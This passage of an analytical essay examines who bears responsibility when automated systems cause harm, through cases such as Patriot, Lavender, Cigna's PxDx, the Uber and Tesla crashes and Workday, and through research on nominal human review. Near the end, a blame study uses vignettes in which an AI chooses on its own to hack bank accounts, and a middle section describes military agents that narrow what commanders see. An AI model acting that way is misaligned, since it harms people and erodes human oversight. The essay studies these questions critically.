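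Responsibility was easier to trace in the first case because one company had made all the choices and a regulator had the power to demand its records. The Patriot chain ran through two armed services and two countries, and the Defense Science Board said there was often too little data to determine exact causes. Speed was the same kind of obstacle in both cases, but opacity and distribution were worse in the Patriot case.

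Both investigations also took place because the harm was obvious. If a reviewer wrongly stops a benefit after 19 seconds, the harm is less visible, and probably nobody will look for the manager who set the pace.

An investigator who goes back far enough will always find some slow human choice, so finding one is not enough to show that a human cause is visible. The choice must still meet the conditions of identification, understanding, opportunity and demonstrable influence. The SEC's order mentions "one of Knight's technicians" but names no employee, and the British summary of the Tornado inquiry lists factors rather than people. From these documents, the public can easily see the choices but cannot tell who made most of them. Knight's liability did not depend on identifying those people. The SEC (2013) announced that the firm would pay $12 million, in the agency's first case under a rule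 that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the market.

### Control exercised in advance

If people can't decide well in the last few seconds, they might set limits on the machine beforehand. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) separates control by design, which people exercise before an engagement, from the power to stop a weapon once it is operating. Suppose a commander allows a drone to attack only mobile radar units inside one 10-kilometer square for the next two hours. The drone may pick a target in a fraction of a second, but an investigator can read the order and find out what the commander knew when giving it.

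Amoroso and colleagues note that the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for limits of this kind on the duration, scope and scale of autonomous weapons' use. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) considers whether people could authorize faster-than-human actions by making a contract beforehand.

The Knight case shows how an advance limit could have helped. The firm had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. The positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, an automatic stop at $2 million would have ended the trading in about a second. People would have had time to choose the limit, and software would have enforced it faster than any supervisor could. Stopping would also have been fairly safe, because the firm would have lost only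 some business. It is more dangerous for a missile battery to stop firing, because the soldiers it protects may be killed.

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, goes further in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He argues that last-minute human overrides are least reliable where the stakes are highest, and that the most important human decisions belong in the design of the system. In his example, a report links a threat to a white van, and soldiers who see one must weigh the risk of ignoring an attacker against the risk of killing civilians. Santoro thinks that balance should be set beforehand in military doctrine and by political leaders, not by a tired operator. In his proposal, operators would watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong instead of second-guessing each target. Engineers and procurement officers would be accountable for their part, and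 those who ignored known faults would face more serious consequences than those who made honest mistakes.

Nobody who sets a weapon's limits in advance can foresee every situation. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) compares a weapon to an arrow. An expert archer senses the wind and shoots during a lull, but the longer the arrow is in the air, the more can change before it lands. A commander who sets limits in the morning may not know that refugees will move into the square by noon. War on the Rocks gives a harder example, in which a strike on an enemy commander would be lawful but would almost certainly wreck secret ceasefire talks that he has joined. A rule could forbid strikes on negotiators, but the people who wrote it might not know about the talks, and sometimes the strike might be justified even if it ended them.

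Santoro replies that people also struggle with novel situations. If a situation is too strange for a model with extensive training data, he sees no reason to expect better from one person under extreme pressure. He limits this claim to cases where the person has only the system's information, and there it is persuasive, but it is less so when someone can get other information. The Patriot crew saw a symbol and had a minute to decide, but the British board thought that a better link to headquarters would have made them more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft. Santoro's plan for operators also has a weakness, because it relies on sustained watchfulness, which Hawley considers unrealistic. Patriot made two fatal mistakes in 11 engagements, so an operator waiting for a pattern to emerge would have had very little evidence.

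The Patriot case also shows that control exercised in advance can fail. People had set the classification criteria and the rules for self-defense beforehand, and the Tornado fell within them. Some of that failure was avoidable, since the board thought criteria written for Iraq would have been much tighter. Shorter authorizations would also help, because less can change in two hours than in two weeks, but someone has to renew them. If a headquarters is responsible for 40 areas and each authorization lasts six hours, 160 renewals come due each day. With one commander on duty at any time, that leaves at most nine minutes for each.

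## Nominal human roles: when approval does not affect the outcome

A person can have plenty of time to decide and still not affect the outcome. The commander in the warehouse example has a whole evening, but a second officer approves the strikes he refuses. Few organizations arrange this so openly. More often, a reviewer has the power to stop a bad decision but works in conditions where she almost never does. To an outsider, she looks much like a reviewer who studies each case and agrees.

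### Quasi-automation

In *Liable, but Not in Control* (2019), the technology-policy researcher Ben Wagner uses "quasi-automation" for a system that is fully automated except that a person rubber-stamps its decisions. He worries that companies will add such a person to avoid legal safeguards that apply only to fully automated decisions.

One of Wagner's examples is a program that border police use to pick out travelers. It combines airline passenger records with other data, such as social media posts, to estimate how likely each traveler is to belong to a criminal group. Officers can in theory ignore a flag, but Wagner thinks they hardly ever do. One reason is that the police also use the searches to test the program, and even searches that find nothing help with this. Officers who obey every flag may therefore not be doing so out of laziness or gullibility. Wagner bases this on conversations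 with people who know the practice, not on search records, so it is fairly weak evidence of how often officers refuse.

He proposes seven criteria for recognizing quasi-automation:

| Criterion | What suggests quasi-automation |
|---|---|
| Time | The person has very little time for each task. |
| Qualification | The person lacks the skills the task requires. |
| Liability | The person bears heavy legal liability if the system fails. |
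| Support | The person gets little help with stressful or tiring work. |
| Adaptation | The person has to adapt to the system, and not the other way round. |
| Information | The person can't see everything relevant to the decision. |
| Agency | The person has no authority to change the decision, or very rarely does so. |

Some of these signs are better evidence of a nominal role than others. Time and information directly limit what a reviewer can do. Liability is more ambiguous, because surgeons, for example, bear a lot of it and also have a lot of control. Wagner argues that an organization may employ an operator mainly to take the blame when the machine fails, but this is plausible only if the operator also has little control. Rare disagreement is ambiguous too, since a reviewer of an excellent system should seldom disagree with it.

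### Three ways to include a person

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify human roles using an idea from computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can compute. An "oracle machine" is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source, here a person, and continue with the answer. A question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. The person may also have an emergency stop that ends the process without a result, but this does not make a question real.

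| Role | Real questions | Mathematical equivalent | Example with a route planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None, but the person can stop the process | Total function | The driver accepts or rejects a single route. |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end, and the answer is the result | Many-one reduction | The driver picks one of several routes. |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly without limit | Turing reduction | The driver and the planner work out the departure time, stops and type of route together. |

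Human limits can make a mathematically possible choice impractical. A program that asks 20 yes-or-no questions could instead list all the possible results at the end, but the list would have about a million entries (2 to the 20th power), and nobody could choose sensibly from it.

The warehouse commander does not reach even the lowest of these levels, because the strike goes ahead whether he approves or refuses. A military lawyer with a working veto is only a trivial monitor, but she can stop the strike and save the building. By "trivial", Chiodo and colleagues mean that the person adds nothing to the calculation, and they acknowledge that stopping a process can be crucial for safety.

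They recommend involved interaction where possible, because each question reveals something about what the program is doing and breaks one large black box into several smaller ones. But they also argue that this unavoidably makes legal responsibility harder to assign, even as it makes the system easier to explain. If a person acts only at the end, an investigator can easily see what that person contributed. After a long exchange, it is much harder to tell which answer, or which calculation between two answers, led to the bad result.

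Suppose an analyst answers ten yes-or-no questions while a program builds a target file, and an investigator wants to know whether her third answer affected the file. The investigator can change that answer and run the program again, but the program may then ask seven questions the analyst never saw, and nobody knows how she would have answered them. This difficulty may be typical, but it isn't mathematically necessary. If her third answer confirmed a false address that the program used in every later step, a log would make her contribution obvious.

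A single human approval at the end of an automated process makes it easy to name the person who approved the decision, but not to show that this person made an informed choice.

### How a reviewer loses influence

A reviewer needs independent information to compare with the machine's output. If a caseworker sees a fraud flag and the income figures behind it, she can check the arithmetic. To find out whether the figures themselves are wrong, she also needs payslips or a call to the employer, which is the kind of checking that Australia's Robodebt scheme removed. Without that checking, she can find only inconsistencies within the program's output.

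A reviewer who has independent evidence may still not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Kahn (2025) notes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that this bias can persist even when evidence contradicts the output. She considers it one of the main dangers of military AI, because most systems in practice are teams of people and machines.

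An accident in March 2018 shows how hard it is to supervise a machine that seldom needs help. An Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian. Chiodo and colleagues report that the human operator was supposed to keep both hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, but the car had needed no intervention for 19 minutes. The operator looked down about six seconds before the collision. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, misclassified them for about four seconds, and warned the operator with 0.2 seconds left. Wagner cites research in which drivers took around 10 seconds to regain basic control of an automated car. Even a warning at the moment of detection would probably have come too late for a distracted operator, though an attentive one might have had time to brake.

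People do not always defer to machines in laboratory experiments. In Douer and Meyer's experiment in Tel Aviv, students relied too little on an accurate system when their task was hard. But they learned immediately whether each answer was right, and nobody pressed them to agree with the system. A claims reviewer who never hears about her mistakes has much less reason to revise her opinion of the software, whether she trusts it too much or too little.

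Workload can leave a reviewer too little time to form any opinion. Wagner cites a figure that the average EU border guard has 12 seconds to decide whether a traveler is legitimate. He also describes Facebook's content moderators, who at the time had a few seconds for each post. Software chose the posts they saw, and other software then checked their decisions for consistency.

An employer can also discourage refusals without forbidding them. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a written explanation and a call from a supervisor, a tired reviewer will approve doubtful cases. The consequences of a mistake can also be unequal. A border officer who lets a flagged traveler through may have to explain why she ignored the warning if the traveler turns out to be a smuggler, but she will probably face no consequences for an unnecessary search. Chiodo and colleagues list a lack of courage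 among the human causes of failure and inappropriate workplace requirements among the external ones. The two are hard to separate because reviewers mostly need courage where the workplace punishes refusals.

### Choices that earlier steps have narrowed

A reviewer with good evidence, enough time and no fear of her superiors will still have little influence if earlier steps have largely determined the outcome. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) that this will happen when armed forces use agents based on large language models for data fusion. Data fusion combines reports from drones, radar, intercepted messages and patrols into one picture of the battlefield. The agents plan their own steps, use tools such as databases and sensors, and keep earlier results in memory.

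Davidovic says it is unclear how far armed forces have gone with this. She knows of no public evidence, for example, that Lattice, Anduril's battle-management software, has such an agent at its core. But she notes that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

An agent can decide as it runs when to ask for human input, whereas programmers of older software fixed this in advance. In one of Davidovic's examples, an agent has recorded that tree shade once changed the apparent color of a type of enemy vehicle. The next time, it accepts lower confidence or sends another sensor to look, without asking anyone. Agents also interpret orders. An agent told to maintain air superiority over a sector sets its own intermediate goals and reprioritizes them when a new radar track appears. The commander receives a coherent picture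 and perhaps a proposed target, but did not make the choices that produced them.

Davidovic compares the commander to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene of a murder and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out an alibi supported by video. The prosecutor charges an innocent person. Without her signature there would have been no charge, but anyone explaining the mistake would begin with what the officer left out. Davidovic concludes that human judgment must help explain why the outcome occurred, and that it is not enough for a human to be a but-for cause.

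Douer and Meyer's entropy measure can be used to estimate roughly how much influence an earlier step can take away from the person who makes the final choice. Suppose an air force will strike exactly one of 200 buildings, each equally likely beforehand. A program cuts the list to four, and an analyst picks one of these in a way nobody could have predicted. The analyst resolves log₂ 4, or 2 bits, of the total uncertainty of log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. Her share is about 26%, even though she chose freely among the four.

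But some narrowing is unavoidable and not always harmful. A prosecutor can ask whether the suspect has an alibi, and a commander who can open the discarded reports may still find what the software missed. Davidovic's argument is strongest when an agent has sifted so much material that nobody could check what it left out in time. She doubts that people could instead supervise the agent in real time, because they would need another AI tool to follow its work. They would then be judging whether the agent was performing as expected, not whether the target was right.

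She supports her argument with hypothetical examples, not trials that compare commanders' decisions with and without an agent. She concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use some of these agents in lethal operations for the foreseeable future. Because she thinks a ban is unrealistic, she recommends better testing and some fixed rules that no language model interprets. She warns that insisting on human sign-off can distract from these measures.

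### Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published *‘Lavender’*, Yuval Abraham's investigation of an Israeli targeting program. The program marks suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as potential bombing targets. Abraham reported that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war in Gaza. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war, according to Progressive Hub's reprint of the article.

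According to a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), officers did not have to check why the program had marked someone or examine the raw intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". This source normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* reports that, according to the investigation, the army knew the program made errors in about 10% of cases.

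In the original passage, the 20-second figure is one person's description of their own habit, but later accounts have made it sound more general. Truthdig says that personnel typically took 20 seconds, and another article on +972's site attributes the admission to "intelligence officers".

If the account is accurate, these reviews could have caught very few mistakes. A 10% error rate across 37,000 people would mean about 3,700 mistakes. Checking a target's sex would catch when the program had marked a woman, but not when it had marked a man with little or no connection to a militant group. At 20 seconds per person, one officer could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours.

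The Israeli military disputes the account. It said that "analysts must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the relevant definitions under international law (The Conversation). It says the computer's output is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). It also rejects "outright" the claim that its AI tools were part of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people (Opinio Juris, *Expedient or Reckless*, 2024).

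A rule that analysts must examine each target can exist even if an officer says he didn't follow it. But the accounts conflict over whether the army tolerated cursory reviews, since the investigation says it gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the program's lists. Outsiders cannot easily settle this, because the officers are anonymous and the target files are secret. According to Fortune (2024), +972 shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, but a second newspaper with the same witnesses adds only limited confirmation. The Conversation mentions a separate report in which an Israeli intelligence source said that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". This supports the claim that reviewers had too much to do, but not the figure of 20 seconds. Records of how long each file was open, what the reviewer looked at and how often reviewers refused approval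 would be much better evidence.

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* gives automation bias, pressure to produce targets, and fatigue as the likely reasons for such hurried reviews. Automation bias may be the least important of these. Officers who never opened the raw intelligence saw no contrary evidence to disregard, and even a very skeptical officer could not have found many errors by checking only whether the target was male.

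### Cigna's PxDx reviews

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, were rejecting claims without opening the patients' files. According to internal documents, they denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

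The system is called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments that it accepts for particular illnesses. When a claim does not match the list, the system marks it for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor at the company, to sign. Former employees said that doctors signed in batches. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..."

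At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of about 78 doctors over the two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He said requiring manual reviews would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more medical directors. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. ProPublica does not report that Cigna punished doctors for refusing to sign, but nobody could have kept up that pace while reading files.

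One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose blood test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill and sent him a letter signed by a medical director. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records had not shown a deficiency before the test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid the bill.

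The doctor named in van Terheyden's letter had probably contributed very little to the denial. Company documents contain more information about who did. In 2014, Cigna officials considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. They estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. They also wrote that it would "create a negative customer experience", but Cigna still added the test. Those officials knew what they were choosing and could have kept paying the claims.

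Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to give details. It described PxDx as a way to speed up payment for routine screenings, and pointed out that the review takes place after treatment and so does not deny anyone care. It has also said that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm" (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). A procedure that automatically compares codes with a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but what Cigna calls it does not affect whether the doctors had any influence.

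Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023, accusing it of denying health claims "en masse without meaningful medical review" (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for denial of benefits but allowed them to amend those claims (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead*, 2025). He let the claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition proceed (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025).

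The health plans stated that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Drozd rejected Cigna's reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He was ruling on a motion to dismiss, when judges generally assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so he interpreted the plans' wording without deciding how Cigna's doctors had worked.

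Drozd also found that three of the six plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx, because a Cigna medical officer stated that the company had not used it to deny their claims and they offered no evidence that it had. If they were mistaken, the mistake is understandable, because a patient who receives a signed letter cannot tell whether the doctor read the file for ten minutes or approved the denial in a batch of 50.

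According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), a fourth plaintiff left the case in August 2026, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by 24 August. Two named plaintiffs remain. The parties proposed that the plaintiffs ask the court by 29 October to let the case proceed as a class action. The existing schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027. A second proposed class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

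### Why override rates mislead

The rate at which reviewers overrule an automated system shows how often they disagree with it, but not whether they are right to. Organizations could still cite this rate as evidence that their reviewers are not rubber-stamping decisions. Wagner's agency criterion encourages this, since he thinks a reviewer who very rarely disagrees probably has too little agency.

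Suppose a program makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. Reviewer A overrides 10 of the wrong ones. Reviewer B overrides 10 recommendations chosen at random. Since 5% of all the recommendations are wrong, B corrects an average of 0.5 errors.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 10 | 0.5 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 0 | 9.5 |
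| Wrong decisions at the end | 40 | 59 |

B leaves more wrong decisions than the 50 that would have remained with no reviewer. If a regulator required a minimum override rate, a reviewer with no time to read the files could meet it by doing what B does.

Checking a sample of their approvals would not help much either. About 4% of A's approvals are wrong (40 of 990), compared with 5% of B's (49.5 of 990), so an investigator would need a large sample to notice the difference. But she could learn a lot from the 20 overrides, because all of A's are correct and almost none of B's are.

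The appropriate override rate also depends on how often the program makes mistakes. A perfect reviewer would override 5% of these recommendations, but only 0.1% if the program made one mistake in 1,000. If a reviewer never overrides anything, an investigator has to find out whether the program made mistakes that the reviewer could have caught.

### When light review is reasonable

Sometimes a person ought to defer to a machine. Kahn gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches them from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the correct angle, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Under the flight manual, pilots must stay "out of the loop" but monitor the launch closely. Kahn says the pilot is still responsible despite having no direct control at that moment.

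The same reasoning can apply to a desk job. Suppose a reviewer working alone would get 80% of the 1,000 cases right, the program gets 95% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 230 cases, of which the program will be right in 190 and the reviewer in 40. If she overrides the program whenever she disagrees, the number of wrong decisions will rise from 50 to 200. She should override it only when she has a particular reason to think that it is wrong, such as a document it did not have. If she never has such a reason, she should approve all the program's decisions.

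Agreement alone does not prove that a reviewer's role is nominal. A light review can be useful if the reviewer can recognize exceptions and act on them. The F/A-18 pilot is watching for exceptions, but a Cigna doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds cannot find any, because the relevant facts are in files the doctor has not opened.

Muney defends PxDx as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna has a right to deny. Opening the patients' files would add nothing if the list were always right. Van Terheyden's file did contain something that mattered, but one successful appeal cannot show how often the list is wrong. Cigna was also unlikely to learn much from appeals, because it expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

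Deference is reasonable only if someone has good evidence that the system is more accurate than the person who defers to it. A pilot can rely on the Navy for that evidence, and a claims doctor has to rely on the company. So when a reviewer has approved everything, an investigator should also find out who told her to trust the system and what that person knew about its mistakes.

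## Where the blame goes when the human cause is unclear

People seldom wait for an investigation before blaming someone. When an automated system does harm, they may blame the nearest operator, who was watching the screen or signed the form. They may blame the machine, which in practice means the company that supplied it. Or nobody may be blamed, because everyone involved can point to someone else. People who can predict where the blame will fall may act on that prediction before anything goes wrong.

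### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) compares this to an operator who absorbs the blame for failures of a wider system that the operator barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot returned control to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down, and the plane stalled. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. French investigators listed the sensors, the cockpit feedback and the training among the causes, while American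 headlines focused on the pilots.

Elish thinks the way regulators certify autopilots encourages blaming the pilot. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. After that, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially fail, even though decades of research show that people handle sudden takeovers badly.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. Because of a software error, the machine indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians gave another. The press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the story broke nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer, and that the technicians could not have known about the fault unless patients complained of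 pain. She therefore expects moral crumple zones mostly when the news breaks at once and the operator seems to have had a chance to prevent the harm.

Elish writes about public perception, mainly in America, and a few well-known accidents cannot show how often operators are blamed unfairly. Her idea is also hard to test. The Air France pilots did make a fatal mistake, so anyone who calls them a moral crumple zone has to say how much blame would have been fair.

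### The Uber crash in Tempe

A fatal crash involving an Uber test car in March 2018 provides better evidence, because federal investigators documented both the operator's conduct and the company's. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat.

Blame fell on Vasquez quickly, as Elish's account would predict. Within about a week, the Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the backup driver. The first official report on the software's failures came two months after the crash.

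The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, later concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact. But the NTSB also found that Uber had made the car much more dependent on her attention:

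- Uber's software could not brake hard just to reduce the force of an unavoidable crash. It relied on the operator to do that.
- Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them.
- Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car.
- Uber could check on its operators afterward by video but rarely did.

The NTSB called long distraction a typical effect of supervising automation. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described the collision as "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019). Elish cites an expectation that Volvo's braking system would have stopped the car in time. If that is right, switching it off was a but-for cause of the collision, as was Vasquez's inattention.

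The legal consequences were shared much less evenly. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. The company reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*.

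Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, no jury resolved the dispute over what she was doing. The authorities said she was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone.

Tempe fits Elish's idea only in part. Vasquez could probably have prevented the death by watching the road, so she had more control than the term "crumple zone" implies. But Uber had given her a task that people do badly and had removed several protections against her failing at it, and she alone faced a criminal charge. The decision to charge only her may have had as much to do with evidence as with any wish to protect Uber. A camera inside the car had recorded where Vasquez looked, second by second. Prosecutors would have found it much harder to show what each manager knew when Uber cut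 the number of employees in the car from two to one.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In a civil case, a jury can divide the blame. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it.

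In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and 67% to McGee. It ordered Tesla to pay $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict and said the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

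The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had a geofence to stop drivers from using Autopilot on that kind of road, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. In a brief supporting Tesla, *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) replies that these features were not standard in 2019 and that no car on sale then would have prevented the crash. The Chamber adds that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that braking for obstacles outside the lane could make cars stop for hazards that aren't there.

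The reply is stronger on braking than on the geofence. Even without stopping the car, a geofence would have made a difference if McGee took his eyes off the road only because he thought the car was driving. Engineering evidence can't show whether he would have reached for the phone anyway, because that depends on his habits.

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in July 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But punitive damages depend on how badly a defendant behaved, and a company with a minority share of responsibility for a crash could still have behaved very badly. Whether Tesla did is one of the issues on appeal. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama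 and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

A jury's percentages have to add up to 100, so Tesla can reduce its share only by increasing McGee's. Chockler and Halpern's scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so McGee and Tesla could both score 1 if the crash needed both his inattention and the car's design. The jury's 33% for Tesla is therefore compatible with the car's design having been necessary for the crash.

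### Workday's defense

It can also be unclear whether to blame an employer or the company that supplies its hiring software. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that screen applicants through software from Workday, and was rejected every time. Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, reports that on 22 June a federal judge in San Francisco let Mobley's proposed class action proceed. Mobley claims that the software violated California civil rights law and the Americans with Disabilities Act, partly by using signs of disability such as gaps in work history. The ruling requires Workday to answer these claims but does not decide whether they are true.

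Workday says its software evaluates qualifications and the employer makes the decision. But Montgomery points out that the employer's reviewers see the software's recommendation before they decide, and don't see how the software reached it. They may therefore be prone to automation bias, and the record will show a human decision even if approval was the only practical option.

The order in which reviewers see applications could matter more than their attitude to the software. Suppose 500 people apply for a job and a program ranks them. A recruiter reads the top 25 files carefully and hires the best candidate. She has made a decision about those 25 people, but not about the applicant in 300th place. If he sues, the supplier can truthfully say that the employer chose whom to hire, and the recruiter that she never rejected him.

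Montgomery compares this with an argument Air Canada made in 2024. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after booking. Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate entity, responsible for its own statements. The tribunal disagreed and held the airline responsible. Montgomery sees the same tactic in both defenses, with an institution blaming the machine or a human, whichever is more useful. But Workday and Air Canada are different companies in different positions, and each could have believed its own argument. Stronger evidence would be a single company telling its customers that its software made hiring decisions for them, then telling a court that it did not.

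Employers' records could test Workday's defense. If recruiters often opened low-ranked applications and interviewed some of those applicants, the employers were making the decisions. The ranking decided most rejections if recruiters almost never did this. Courts may hold both Workday and the employer responsible. Montgomery says that employers must answer for discriminatory results whether they built the screening tool or bought it. Montgomery also says that the same judge had earlier accepted that a supplier can share liability when an employer hands over part of its hiring.

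### Experiments on blame

Operators may also blame themselves. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI system grayed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they felt.

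Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else. Having two actions instead of six made no significant difference. The one-action group could still reject the action, but did so in only about 3% of decisions, probably because rejecting it would not have saved the drone.

No available action would have prevented the last crash, so by the but-for test nobody's choice caused it. Yet participants with two or more actions felt more responsible than those with one. An operator in a real control room might accept blame for a disaster she could not have stopped, because she had buttons to choose from. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering pseudo-choices. Their participants were online volunteers flying an imaginary drone, so the results are weak evidence of how responsible a professional would feel after a real crash.

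How observers divide blame depends heavily on who chose the harmful act. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies, with 50 British and American participants in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Participants read a story in which someone hacks bank accounts for money, then rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

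| Story | Average blame for the AI | Average blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The human tells the AI to hack banks | 47 | 87 |
| The human asks the AI for money, and the AI decides to hack banks | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the method | 73 | 49 |
| The AI tells the human to hack banks | 57 | 87 |
| The AI asks the human for money, and the human decides to hack banks | 26 | 94 |

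When one party gave an innocent goal and the other chose the crime, participants mostly blamed the one who chose it. When both parties knowingly took part, participants blamed the human more, whether the human gave the order or carried it out. Being closest to the harm was therefore not enough to receive most of the blame, which complicates Elish's account, in which the nearest human absorbs it.

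Participants blamed the user less when the story included other parties. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped security tests, the user's blame fell but participants' view of the AI barely changed. In another version, the AI had two parts, a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. The user still only asked for money, but their average blame fell from 50 to 28. The two figures come from different groups of people, and ratings of a short story are not jury verdicts. Still, they suggest that a defendant could reduce its share of the blame by describing the technology in more detail.

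Carro and Lagnado's participants assigned blame to the AI, but a court cannot order a program to pay damages. Unless a court holds the supplier or the user liable, that blame would in practice fall on nobody.

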